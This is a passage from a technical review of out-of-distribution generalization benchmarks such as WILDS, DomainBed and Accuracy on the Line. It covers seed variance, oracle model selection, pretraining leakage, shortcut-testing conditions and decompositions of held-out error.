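| iWildCam, macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| iWildCam, average accuracy | 75.7% | 71.6% |
| FMoW, average accuracy | 59.7% | 53.0% |
| FMoW, worst-region accuracy | 58.3% | 32.3% |

In Camelyon17, the model predicts whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains a tumour. The patches come from 50 slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Three hospitals supply the training data, the fourth is used to choose the model and the fifth to test it. Accuracy was 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. Koh and colleagues picked the fifth for testing because its patches looked the most different, so 70.3% is not an estimate of accuracy at a typical new hospital.

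The 93.2% is probably too high, because the fresh patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, and neighbouring patches overlap. Part of the 23-point drop may come from testing on new patients, which would also lower accuracy at the three training hospitals.

iWildCam contains 203,029 photographs from 323 wildlife cameras, and the model has to give each one of 182 labels, including one for empty pictures. Koh and colleagues assigned the cameras at random: 243 for training, 32 for choosing the model and 48 for testing. They prefer macro F1 to accuracy. F1 combines two shares for each label: how many of its photographs the model finds, and how many of the model's identifications are correct. Macro F1 averages this score over all labels, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. By this measure the drop is 16 points, compared with four for accuracy, which depends mostly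 on common animals and empty pictures.

FMoW contains satellite images, which the model sorts into 62 types of building or land use. Training uses images from before 2013 and the final test uses images from 2016 onwards. All five world regions occur in both, so the shift combines new years with known regions:

| Region | Before 2013, fresh examples | From 2016 | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% | 36.8 |
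| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% | 5.7 |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% | 3.5 |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% | 2.8 |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% | 10.8 |

Africa has the second-highest accuracy in the earlier period and by far the lowest in the later one. The average falls by only 6.7 points and the minimum by 26, so neither reflects Africa's 37-point drop. Testing the regions only in the earlier period would not have revealed it.

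Koh and colleagues also tried invariant risk minimisation, group DRO and CORAL, which aligns the statistics of features between environments. These methods generally did no better than ordinary training. The exception was a dataset of online comments in which all the groups occur in training, where group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%.

### Variation between random seeds

Koh and colleagues trained ten networks on Camelyon17 with the same settings but different random seeds, which determine a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. The networks' accuracy at the test hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. If the results are roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of ten such networks will typically be about 20 points apart.

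Koh and colleagues describe the networks as consistently accurate at the training hospitals, but the standard deviation there was 5.2 points, not much smaller than at the test hospital. The standard deviation at the fourth hospital was lower, at 3.1 points, partly because they stopped each training run when accuracy at that hospital was highest, which evens out the results there. They found that some networks did well both in and out of distribution, but they could not reliably identify those networks from the training and validation data.

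With ten seeds, the standard error of the mean at the test hospital is two points, and with three it would be almost four. Koh and colleagues therefore ask for ten seeds on Camelyon17, compared with three on the other datasets. Even with ten seeds, ERM's 70.3% and group DRO's 68.4% are too close to distinguish, but ERM's lead over CORAL's 59.5% is more than three standard errors.

Of the four methods, those with higher accuracy at one held-out hospital tend to have lower accuracy at the other. ERM, for example, has the lowest accuracy at the fourth hospital and the highest at the fifth.

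### Is the held-out environment simply harder?

Accuracy can drop because a model never trained on data from the held-out environment, or because the task is harder there. To separate the two, a researcher can train a second model that also gets some data from the held-out environment, and test both on the remaining data. Let $a_T$ be accuracy on fresh examples from the training environments, $a_H$ the first model's accuracy in the held-out environment and $a_H^{+}$ the second model's. Then

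$$a_T-a_H=\underbrace{(a_T-a_H^{+})}_{\text{difference in difficulty}}+\underbrace{(a_H^{+}-a_H)}_{\text{loss from missing data}} .$$

Koh and colleagues ran this control on several datasets. In one of them, RxRx1, the task is to identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells in a microscope image received, and the environments are experimental batches.

| | $a_T$ | $a_H$ | $a_H^{+}$ | Difficulty (points) | Missing data (points) |
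|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 93.2% | 71.0% | 82.9% | 10.3 | 11.9 |
| FMoW, average | 59.7% | 53.0% | 57.4% | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| FMoW, worst region | 58.3% | 32.3% | 48.6% | 9.7 | 16.3 |
| RxRx1 | 35.9% | 29.9% | 39.8% | −3.9 | 9.9 |

On RxRx1, accuracy drops six points in the ordinary comparison. This understates the effect of the shift, because the held-out batches contain more of the most common cell type and are slightly easier. In the control, which uses a second model trained partly on images from the held-out batches, the gap is about ten points. Some of that gap may arise because the second model had trained on another image of the same cell sample.

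For Camelyon17, the second model's training data included only one of the test hospital's ten slides. The model would probably have done better with more slides, so the table likely overstates the difference in difficulty and understates the loss from missing data.

One task uses records of police stops in New York to predict whether a pedestrian stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. Accuracy differed widely between racial groups and between locations. Training control models specifically on the groups or locations with the worst results did not reduce the differences, which indicates that they were not caused by a failure to generalise. A shortage of data was not the cause either, because the groups with the lowest performance, Black and Hispanic pedestrians, made up more than 90% of the stops. Koh and colleagues conclude that the data are noisier for some groups, possibly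 because of biased policing.

Dong and colleagues provide a similar control by training a model only on data from the held-out environment:

| Held-out environment | ERM, trained elsewhere | Trained on this environment |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen 1 (video and sound) | 57.5% | 60.2% |
| Kitchen 3 (video and sound) | 60.7% | 76.8% |
| Motor, operating condition 1 | 42.3% | 99.8% |

Kitchen 1 has the lowest accuracy of the dataset's three kitchens, but training a model there raises it only a little. ERM is slightly more accurate on Kitchen 3, but training elsewhere lowers accuracy there by 16 points. A method that targets the worst kitchen would therefore focus on Kitchen 1, which has the least to gain.

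The control is hard to interpret if accuracy stays low even with training data from the held-out environment, because the labels may be noisy or the network may be unable to learn the task. Koh and colleagues ran into the second problem with data on how proteins bind to DNA, where they could not train one model that worked for all cell types at once. The control also needs enough labelled data from the held-out environment for both training and testing.

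Assigning environments at random is a partial substitute, since it makes training and held-out environments equally hard on average, but any particular split can still be uneven. On iWildCam, accuracy was 62.7% on the 32 cameras used to choose the model and 71.6% on the 48 test cameras, partly because the first set had fewer empty pictures. Macro F1 was higher on the first set, at 37.4 compared with 31.0 on the test cameras.

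### Choosing a model on the held-out environments

Suppose a team trains ten networks on Camelyon17 and reports only the one with the highest accuracy at the test hospital. If accuracy there has a mean of 70.3% and a standard deviation of 6.4 points across networks, the best of ten will score about 80% on average. The team would appear to have gained ten points without improving its method. The chosen network may really be better at that hospital, but this does not show that it would be better at a new one.

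In DomainBed, oracle selection changes how methods rank. On the Coloured MNIST environment with the reversed colour link, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report 10.1% accuracy for invariant risk minimisation with training-environment validation and 65.2% with oracle selection, while ERM rises only from 10.0% to 30.0%. In the average over all seven datasets, oracle selection moves invariant risk minimisation from eighth place out of nine to second. A paper that used oracle selection for its own method and an ordinary rule for ERM could report a large gain that comes entirely from the choice of rule.

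The held-out data can also influence the choice less directly. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that researchers may narrow the range of settings they search after seeing which ones worked on the test environment. To measure how much test information can inflate results, they chose settings separately for each held-out environment in DomainNet and in NICO++, a set of photographs with six kinds of background. This raised average accuracy by 0.07 to 1.26 points over training-environment validation. The largest gain exceeds the one-point margin in DomainBed.

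When the same combination of settings had to be used for all three held-out environments, the inflation fell by 35% to 79%, to between 0.04 and 0.72 points. Settings that suit one environment by chance are less likely to suit all three. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend testing every trained model on several held-out environments.

WILDS keeps a separate set of environments for choosing the model, so the test environments don't influence the choice. Koh and colleagues found that this worked at least as well as choosing by accuracy in the training environments. DomainBed's results point the other way, possibly because its datasets have only a few environments, which differ greatly from one another. A separate validation environment keeps the test fair but can still lead to a poor choice. On Camelyon17, choosing by accuracy at the fourth hospital would have rejected ERM, the method with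 the highest accuracy at the fifth.

### Pretraining on data like the test

Most networks in these benchmarks have already learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, before training on the benchmark. If the held-out environment also consists of photographs, the network may do well there because of that earlier training rather than anything it learned from the training environments.

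Yu and colleagues tested this by comparing two ways of training a pretrained network. Fine-tuning adjusts all its weights, while linear probing adjusts only the last layer and so relies more on what the network already knows. These are accuracies in the held-out environment:

| Held-out environment | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| PACS, photographs | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| PACS, art | 71.8% | 86.1% |
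| PACS, cartoons | 53.8% | 80.4% |
| PACS, sketches | 45.9% | 77.1% |
| Office-Home, average of four | 67.9% | 65.5% |

Linear probing does about as well as fine-tuning on photographs and far worse on sketches. Yu and colleagues used a standard measure of the distance between sets of images to compare each environment with ImageNet. They found that the closer an environment was to ImageNet, the better linear probing generally did relative to fine-tuning. Freezing more layers also raised accuracy in four environments that resemble ImageNet.

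Yu and colleagues then replaced the pretrained network with a self-supervised one, which had learned from images without labels. On Office-Home, linear probing now scored 43.4% and fine-tuning 57.3%. They take this as evidence that the earlier advantage came from ImageNet's labels. However, self-supervised features may be less suited to linear probing, which adjusts only one layer, whether or not the test resembles ImageNet. The relation with distance is therefore stronger evidence of leakage than the change of pretraining.

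Yu and colleagues propose using self-supervised pretraining or random starting weights, and testing each trained model in several environments. When they re-ran ten methods under these rules, the ranking changed. The protocol compares training methods more fairly, but it is less informative about the accuracy of systems in use, since most developers will choose whatever pretraining works best. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for training from scratch.

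The problem is greater for CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions from the web. It can classify a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes, with no training on the task. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, tested it this way on DomainNet. Their results can be set beside DomainBed's for ERM, although the test images may not be identical:

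| DomainNet environment | ERM, trained on the other five | CLIP, no DomainNet training | CLIP after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 60.6% | 80.5% | 73.3% |
| Clip art | 58.4% | 64.3% | 53.0% |
| Sketches | 49.7% | 57.9% | 45.5% |
| Paintings | 46.3% | 54.4% | 47.0% |
| Infographics | 19.2% | 41.6% | 34.0% |
| Doodles | 12.8% | 12.1% | 0.3% |

CLIP does better everywhere except on doodles, perhaps because few captioned pictures on the web look like them. Because CLIP was trained on such pictures, holding out the sketches in DomainNet does not make sketches new to it. Son and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which other researchers retrained CLIP on natural images only, and its out-of-distribution accuracy fell to about the level of models trained on ImageNet alone. This is the most direct evidence that CLIP's success on unusual styles depends on having seen them in training.

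Retraining CLIP without particular styles takes a lot of compute, so Son and colleagues used unlearning as an approximation. They trained the network until its internal representations of DomainNet images were hard to distinguish from those of random noise, while continuing ordinary training on captioned images to preserve its other abilities. The last column of the table shows the result. Accuracy on ImageNet photographs also fell, from 54.2% to 48.8%, so lower accuracy after unlearning may partly reflect general damage to the network.

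Son and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned model on ImageNet. MIRO, a method that uses the pretrained model to guide fine-tuning, scored 74.1% on ImageNet photographs, compared with 69.8% for regular fine-tuning. But MIRO was 19 points worse out of distribution, scoring 33.2% compared with 52.6% on ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet classes as art, toys and other renditions.

Their own method separates information about style from information about class, using 4,096 generated images in 512 styles. It averaged 52.1% over 33 datasets, against 49.0% for regular fine-tuning that also used the captioned images. This also suggests that specialised methods can beat ordinary training by more than one point, although regular fine-tuning did not have the generated images.

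To make the test harder, Son and colleagues chose those 33 datasets to cover a wide range of distances from ImageNet, scored by how unusual both the images and the class names were. For the original CLIP, the gain from fine-tuning on ImageNet shrank as the distance grew, with a correlation of −0.76. The correlation was −0.61 when the score used only class names and just −0.10 when it used only images. The harder test therefore seems to measure mainly how well CLIP handles unfamiliar classes, whereas DomainBed and WILDS mostly keep the classes fixed and change the hospital, camera or style.

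## Plots with one point for each of many models

Choosing a model by its in-distribution accuracy makes sense only if models that do better in the training environments also tend to do better in held-out ones. Researchers can check this by training many models on the same data and plotting each as one point.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted more than 3,000 models this way in *Accuracy on the Line*. For many pairs of datasets, the points lie close to a rising line. If this held for every pair, a researcher could choose between models without any held-out data.

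### How well the line fits

For each pair, Miller and colleagues trained models on the first dataset and tested them on new examples from both. The models range from nearest neighbours and random forests to modern neural networks. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy that a straight line accounts for, after a change of scale explained below.

| Training data | Held-out data | R² | Models |
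|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | CIFAR-10.2, collected again in a similar way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from another source | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, collected again in a similar way | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
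| iWildCam, pretrained models | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

Changing a network's size, stopping its training early or training it on as little as 1% of CIFAR-10 moved its point along the line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy. Earlier theory did not predict this regularity. When the two distributions are far apart, its bounds allow models with the same in-distribution accuracy to have very different out-of-distribution accuracies.

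### The probit scale

The line is straight only after a probit transform of both accuracies. The transform, $\Phi^{-1}$, maps each accuracy to the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. It turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. Near 100% it stretches the scale, so the step from 95% to 99% is longer than the step from 80% to 90%.

Suppose pneumonia models follow the invented line

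$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{out-of-distribution accuracy})=0.4\times\Phi^{-1}(\text{in-distribution accuracy}).$$

A model with 95% in-distribution accuracy has a probit value of 1.645. Multiplying by 0.4 gives 0.658, and converting back gives 74.5%. Other models convert in the same way:

| In-distribution accuracy | Probit value | Probit value × 0.4 | Out-of-distribution accuracy | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
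| 80% | 0.842 | 0.337 | 63.2% | 16.8 |
| 90% | 1.282 | 0.513 | 69.6% | 20.4 |
| 95% | 1.645 | 0.658 | 74.5% | 20.5 |
| 99% | 2.326 | 0.931 | 82.4% | 16.6 |

### Keeping the ranking and keeping the accuracy

All four models in this table lie exactly on the line and keep their ranking, yet each loses at least 16 points. A close fit is evidence that models that do better in training environments also do better in held-out ones, but not that any of them does well there. On FMoW, the fit is nearly perfect, but worst-region accuracy with ordinary training fell by 26 points.

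The ranking is also less certain among similar models. R² is high partly because the plots include very weak and very strong models. If out-of-distribution accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.4 on the probit scale and R² is 0.99, the scatter around the line has a standard deviation of 0.04, or about 1.3 percentage points near 75% accuracy. On the invented line, a model with 95.3% in-distribution accuracy should beat one with 95.0% by only 0.4 points in held-out environments, so the scatter could easily reverse their order.

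Miller and colleagues recommend the line as a baseline for methods meant to improve robustness. A model above the line does better in held-out environments than its in-distribution accuracy predicts, an advantage known as effective robustness. This measure can also mislead. If a coin flip replaces the 95% model's answer for half of all patients, its accuracy falls to 72.5% in distribution and 62.2% in held-out environments. The line predicts 59.4% in held-out environments for that in-distribution accuracy, so the altered model lies almost three points above the line, even though it is less accurate than the original everywhere.

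### Why a line appears, and where it breaks

Miller and colleagues show how a line can arise in a simple model of the data. Two classes form round, bell-shaped clouds in $d$ dimensions. In the held-out data, the distance between the centres changes by a factor $\alpha$ and the spread $\sigma$ by a factor $\gamma$, and the centres also shift by an amount $\beta$ in a random direction. For a linear classifier, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

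$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{out}})-\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}})\right|\le\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}} .$$

The invented line corresponds to $\alpha/\gamma=0.4$. With many dimensions, the right-hand side is close to zero because a random direction hardly overlaps with the one direction a classifier uses. The proof requires the shift to be independent of the classifier. A reversed shortcut violates this condition because it changes the feature that trained models have learned to use.

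The theory also requires the noise to have the same correlations in both environments. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding two kinds of noise to CIFAR-10 images. R² was 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images, but only 0.44 when the noise was independent from pixel to pixel.

On Camelyon17, the tumour dataset from five hospitals, the points do not form a clear line. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the held-out hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation, and strong data augmentation only reduced it. One possible cause is that many patches come from the same few slides, so the test set is effectively much smaller than its number of patches suggests. To explore this, Miller and colleagues built CIFAR-10 sets from altered copies of a few images. Reducing the variety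 of the test set in this way increased the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy much more than doing the same to the training set.

Pretraining sometimes changes which line a model falls on. Networks pretrained on ImageNet fell on the same line as others on CIFAR-10.2 and FMoW but on a different one on iWildCam. ImageNet models that classified CIFAR-10 images without training on CIFAR-10 were closer to the diagonal, though still below it. Miller and colleagues infer that part of the usual drop in accuracy comes from training on CIFAR-10 and part from harder images in the newer set.

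### Estimating the line without labels

Fitting the line normally requires labels from the held-out environment. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to estimate it without those labels. Two models' agreement is the share of images they label the same way, correctly or not. When accuracies lie on a line, the agreements between pairs of neural networks also lie on a line, with largely the same slope and offset.

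A new hospital could therefore send X-rays without diagnoses. The researcher measures how often pairs of models agree on these X-rays and on fresh examples from the training hospitals, then fits a line to the agreement rates. The researcher uses this line to estimate each model's accuracy at the new hospital from its in-distribution accuracy. The estimate is unreliable if the agreement rates do not lie on a line.

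The method appears to have worked better in its original tests than similar methods have since. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten ways of predicting out-of-distribution performance, including this one, using 1,444 models and 29 datasets. Most of the methods did well on artificial corruptions such as blur but generally failed on natural shifts. One danger is that models may share a shortcut. For example, two models that both follow colour in Coloured MNIST agree on every image in every environment, including the one where they are mostly wrong.

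### Four patterns in 172 pairs of datasets

In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) studied a wider range of shifts. They took nine types of image network pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuned more than 31,000 copies under different settings, and tested them on 172 pairs of in-distribution and out-of-distribution datasets. Only some pairs showed a clear rising line. The table lists the four patterns they found and how each is usually interpreted. These interpretations draw partly on a later summary in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022).

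| Pattern | Reading | Value of in-distribution accuracy for choosing a model |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | The shift is mild, so improvements carry over | High |
| Vertical line | Several solutions fit the training environments equally well but differ elsewhere ("underspecification") | None, because the models score alike |
| Horizontal line near zero | The shift is so severe that nothing carries over | None, because every model fails |
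| No clear trend | Also underspecification, perhaps on a harder task | Low |

Wenzel and colleagues doubt that a vertical line simply means the in-distribution test is too easy to separate good networks from bad. If it did, the same networks should do best on every held-out dataset, but their order seemed largely random from one pair of datasets to another.

Averaging over datasets hides these differences. The most accurate of the nine network types fell from an average of 89.9% in distribution to 63.6% out of distribution, and the least accurate fell from 85.5% to 55.7%. Every type lost 26 to 30 points, but none overtook another that had higher average in-distribution accuracy, even though many individual pairs show no linear relationship.

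Wenzel and colleagues never found higher in-distribution accuracy systematically going with lower out-of-distribution accuracy. They therefore advise maximising in-distribution accuracy even where the two are only weakly related. Accuracy on other held-out datasets predicted performance on a new dataset better than in-distribution accuracy did, and they call it the most reliable of the model selection methods they studied.

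### Falling trends and the choice of models to plot

Teney and colleagues did find falling trends, and argue that earlier studies missed them by plotting too narrow a range of models. Their main experiment uses ten networks that Koh and colleagues had trained on Camelyon17 with different random seeds. Teney and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network, from ten random starting points and for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 ordinary classifiers.

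They then repeated the retraining with a method that encourages variety. It trains 24 last layers at once, $g_1,\dots,g_{24}$, on the frozen features $h$ of each image $x$, and minimises

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{classification}}+\lambda\sum_{x}\sum_{i<j}\nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h),\qquad \lambda=10 .$$

The gradient $\nabla_h g_i$ shows which features classifier $i$ depends on. If two classifiers depend on the same features, the product of their gradients is large, so the second term pushes them towards different features. This gave another 24,000 classifiers.

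Among ordinary classifiers built on the same network, longer training tended to raise in-distribution accuracy slightly and lower accuracy at the held-out hospital. The varied classifiers cover a much wider range and make the pattern easier to see. For some networks, held-out accuracy first rises with in-distribution accuracy and then falls, so the classifier with the highest in-distribution accuracy is not the best one for the held-out hospital. The pattern was clearer for some of the ten networks than for others.

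To show how a study could miss this, Teney and colleagues replotted their own results. They kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes and put all ten networks in one plot. This gave a vertical line like the one Wenzel and colleagues had reported. The same problem affects Spawrious. Lynch and colleagues tuned every method for in-distribution accuracy, which left almost no variation on that axis, and they reported no correlation. Teney and colleagues object that such a narrow slice of the plot could not have revealed a correlation.

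They also tested five other datasets with standard training methods, plotting every pass through the data for ten seeds per method:

| Dataset | Out-of-distribution measure | Relation to in-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts of scientific preprints, 172 categories | Accuracy in another period | Clear trade-off |
| Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy | Clear trade-off |
| CivilComments (online comments) | Worst-group accuracy | Trade-off when fine-tuning the whole network, hardly any when training only the last layer |
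| Yearbook portraits | Accuracy in another period | Mostly rising, small trade-off among the best models |
| Hospital readmissions | Accuracy in another period | Mostly rising |

Teney and colleagues count inverse trends on four of the five, but only the first two are strong throughout. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, all the groups also occur in training, so these results concern known groups rather than new environments. They fit Idrissi and colleagues' finding that worst-group accuracy often peaks early in training. Many points are successive checkpoints of one run, so they are not independent. The results show that falling trends do occur in real data but, as Teney and colleagues acknowledge, not how common they are.

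Methods that build in knowledge about tissue images have exceeded both the highest in-distribution and the highest out-of-distribution accuracy in the Camelyon17 experiment, so the trade-off does not hold for every method on this dataset. Without labelled images from the new hospital, a researcher would not know where out-of-distribution accuracy starts to fall as in-distribution accuracy rises.

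Teney and colleagues suggest that the pattern depends on the size of the shift, with a rising line for small shifts, vertical or falling trends for larger ones, and a horizontal line for extreme ones. Some earlier results they reviewed fit this order. The two accuracies moved in opposite directions on three tests of whether one sentence follows from another, where the shifts were severe, but rose together on question answering, where the shifts were milder. The order remains informal, and without an independent measure of shift size, one cannot use it to predict which pattern a new dataset will show.

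### Curves between majority and minority groups

Sometimes the points follow a curve. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, plotted accuracy on a majority group against accuracy on a minority group and found an upward-bending curve, which they call a "moon shape". It appeared across network types, settings, training times and degrees of imbalance between the groups. Strengthening the shortcut in the training data made the curve more pronounced.

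Teney and colleagues describe the same results as a falling part and a rising part with a turning point between them. This is probably because models that rely more on the shortcut gain accuracy in the majority and lose it in the minority, whereas models that also learn the stable feature gain accuracy in both. A straight line fitted to one part of the curve would give poor predictions for models on the other part.

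### When a held-out set can test for a shortcut

Many of the specialised methods in DomainBed and WILDS try to stop models from using shortcuts, and they rarely beat ordinary training. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, put this down to the benchmarks. They argue that most held-out sets do not change the shortcuts enough to make using them harmful. A set can test for reliance on a shortcut only if a model that ignores the shortcut does better there than one that uses it:

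$$\text{acc}_H(\text{stable features only})>\text{acc}_H(\text{stable features and shortcut}).$$

They call a benchmark that fails to meet this condition misspecified.

An invented example shows how much a shortcut has to change. A pneumonia model can use two scores, one from the lungs and one from the mark of the scanner. At the training hospitals, each score alone gives the right diagnosis for 84.1% of patients. The scores are normally distributed with independent errors, and a model that adds them is right for 92.1%. The lungs are equally informative everywhere, but the mark is not:

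| Accuracy of the mark alone at the held-out hospital | Lungs and mark | Lungs only |
|---|---|---|
| 84.1% (as in training) | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| 69.1% (weaker) | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| 50.0% (uninformative) | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| 30.9% (reversed) | 63.8% | 84.1% |

The two models tie when the mark alone is right for 66.1% of patients, so the condition can hold without the shortcut reversing. In the second row, the model that uses both scores loses more than six points of accuracy because the shortcut has weakened, but it is still more accurate than the model that ignores the mark. A weaker shortcut can therefore account for an entire drop in accuracy and still be worth using.

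On a plot, the points rise from the lungs-only model to the combined model for the first two rows and fall for the last two. A third model, which gives the mark half as much weight as the lungs, scores 91.0% in distribution and 86.8% in the second row, where its accuracy is higher than that of both other models. With this model added, the points for the second row rise and then fall, as they did for some of the Camelyon17 networks.

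Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that a strong rising line should not appear when the condition holds. They audited leading datasets and found that most show such a line, which would make them unsuitable for testing whether a method removes shortcuts. They also warn against averaging results over datasets. For example, DomainBed's overall average combines Coloured MNIST, where following the shortcut is disastrous, with six datasets that have no planted shortcut.

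Other results in this section can be sorted in a similar way. FMoW fails the test, with an R² of 0.984. The newly collected versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet also fail, although they were never meant to test for shortcuts. Coloured MNIST passes by construction when its colour link is reversed. Waterbirds, Camelyon17 and CivilComments with fine-tuning may pass, because Teney and colleagues found falling trends for them.

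Benchmarks without a line are only candidates for being well-specified, because a missing line does not prove that the condition holds. Pixel noise destroyed the line on CIFAR-10 without reversing any known shortcut. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, combined with nuisance features, can be enough to produce a falling trend. On Camelyon17, the small number of slides may contribute to the missing line. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about the research by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), therefore goes too far when it describes benchmarks without a line as well-specified.

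The inference from a rising line to a misspecified benchmark has a gap as well, because it depends on which models are in the plot. Take three models that all add the lung score and the mark with equal weight, but read the lungs with increasing skill. Where the mark has reversed, as in the last row of the table, their accuracies are:

| | In distribution | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Basic reading of the lungs | 92.1% | 63.8% |
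| Better reading | 96.1% | 76.0% |
| Best reading | 98.3% | 85.6% |

On the probit scale, these points lie exactly on a rising line, even though the shortcut has reversed and the first model would gain 20 percentage points by ignoring it. The points line up because all three models rely equally on the mark. A plot can show whether a held-out set can reveal a shortcut only if it includes models that differ in how much they use the shortcut, such as the classifiers of Teney and colleagues.

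### A bad benchmark or a world with few reversals

A rising line could also mean that harmful reversals are rare in practice. Wenzel and colleagues suggest that trade-offs may be uncommon in test sets that weren't chosen to be adversarial. The iWildCam results for pretrained models give this view some support. The held-out cameras are a random sample of the source, so if models with higher in-distribution accuracy are also more accurate on those cameras, in-distribution accuracy is a reasonable guide to accuracy on the next camera, whatever features the models use. Forcing a model to ignore a helpful shortcut could make it less accurate on that camera.

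Rejecting every dataset with a rising line would also bias the comparison of methods. Only datasets where shortcuts do harm would remain, so methods that remove shortcuts would look useful even if such harm is rare.

On the other hand, the benchmarks may miss the cases that matter most. Stanford HAI gives the example of a model for detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis as treatment, and the model learned to look for the tube. Other hospitals insert tubes too, so the shortcut would probably work there, and a plot of many such models might show a rising line. The models would still fail on patients whose collapsed lung nobody has diagnosed yet. A good average can hide these failures. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues,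 2025) reports large subsets of standard held-out sets in which the trend is reversed.

The right explanation depends on how the held-out environments were chosen. If they are a random sample of the places where people will use the model, a rising line is evidence about those places, and calling the benchmark misspecified means only that it can't be used to answer a different question. Most benchmarks instead use environments for which data happened to be available, so a rising line doesn't show how often shortcuts reverse elsewhere.

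Testing for a shortcut requires data in which that shortcut is known to change. A later version of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that alter shortcuts. For the chest tubes, the most useful test set would be X-rays taken before treatment, which could come from the training hospitals themselves.

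## Splitting the held-out error into its causes

Low held-out accuracy can have several causes, each needing a different remedy. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports a typical case from Camelyon17, a tumour dataset from five hospitals. The model was 96.8% accurate on the training hospitals and 96.6% on fresh examples from them, but only 78.7% and 67.3% at the two held-out hospitals. The first two figures make it unlikely that the model merely memorised its training images. They don't show whether it fails to detect tumours in tissue prepared elsewhere, detects them but uses the wrong threshold, or was tested on images that are harder for any model.

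### Four terms that add up to the held-out error

Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues propose a way to separate such causes in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2021). They treat a network as two parts. The feature extractor turns an image into a list of numbers, and the last layer, or head, turns those numbers into a label. With the feature extractor fixed, they compare four error rates, each averaged over environments:

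- $E_0$ is the trained network's error on fresh examples from the training environments.
- $E_1$ is the lowest error that any head could reach in the held-out environments.
- $E_2$ is the held-out error of the head that works best for training and held-out environments together.
- $E_3$ is the trained network's error in the held-out environments.

The held-out error is then a sum of four terms:

$$E_3=\underbrace{E_0}_{\text{poor fit in training}}+\underbrace{(E_1-E_0)}_{\text{inseparable classes}}+\underbrace{(E_2-E_1)}_{\text{no common head}}+\underbrace{(E_3-E_2)}_{\text{missed head}} .$$

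The sum is exact because $E_0$, $E_1$ and $E_2$ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. The last three terms add up to the between-environment gap. Galstyan and colleagues call the first term underfitting, but they measure it on fresh examples, so it also includes errors due to memorisation.

Suppose a pneumonia network reduces each X-ray to a single score, and its head is a cut-off above which it diagnoses pneumonia. There are equally many training and held-out hospitals, and only three possible cut-offs:

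| Cut-off | Error, training hospitals | Error, held-out hospitals | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| Middle | 15% | 25% | 20% |
| High | 30% | 20% | 25% |

Training picks the low cut-off, so $E_0$ is 10% and $E_3$ is 40%. The high cut-off is best for the held-out hospitals ($E_1$ = 20%), and the middle one is best for both sets together ($E_2$ = 25%). The four terms are therefore 10, 10, 5 and 15 points.

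The missed head is the largest term, even though training worked correctly. The middle cut-off is five points worse at the training hospitals, so nobody would choose it from those hospitals' data alone. Finding it requires labelled images from the held-out hospitals or a training method that happens to favour it. The ten points due to inseparable classes would remain at any cut-off, and removing them requires better features.

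Terms can be negative, for example when the held-out images are easier. Galstyan and colleagues prove that each term is at least zero on average over all ways of dividing the environments into training and held-out sets, provided the two sets are equally large and training finds the best possible network. They also assume that the classes have the same proportions in every environment. If a held-out hospital has more patients from an easy class, its lower error can hide a real loss. The analysis also needs labels from the held-out environments.

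### Coloured digits and tumour images

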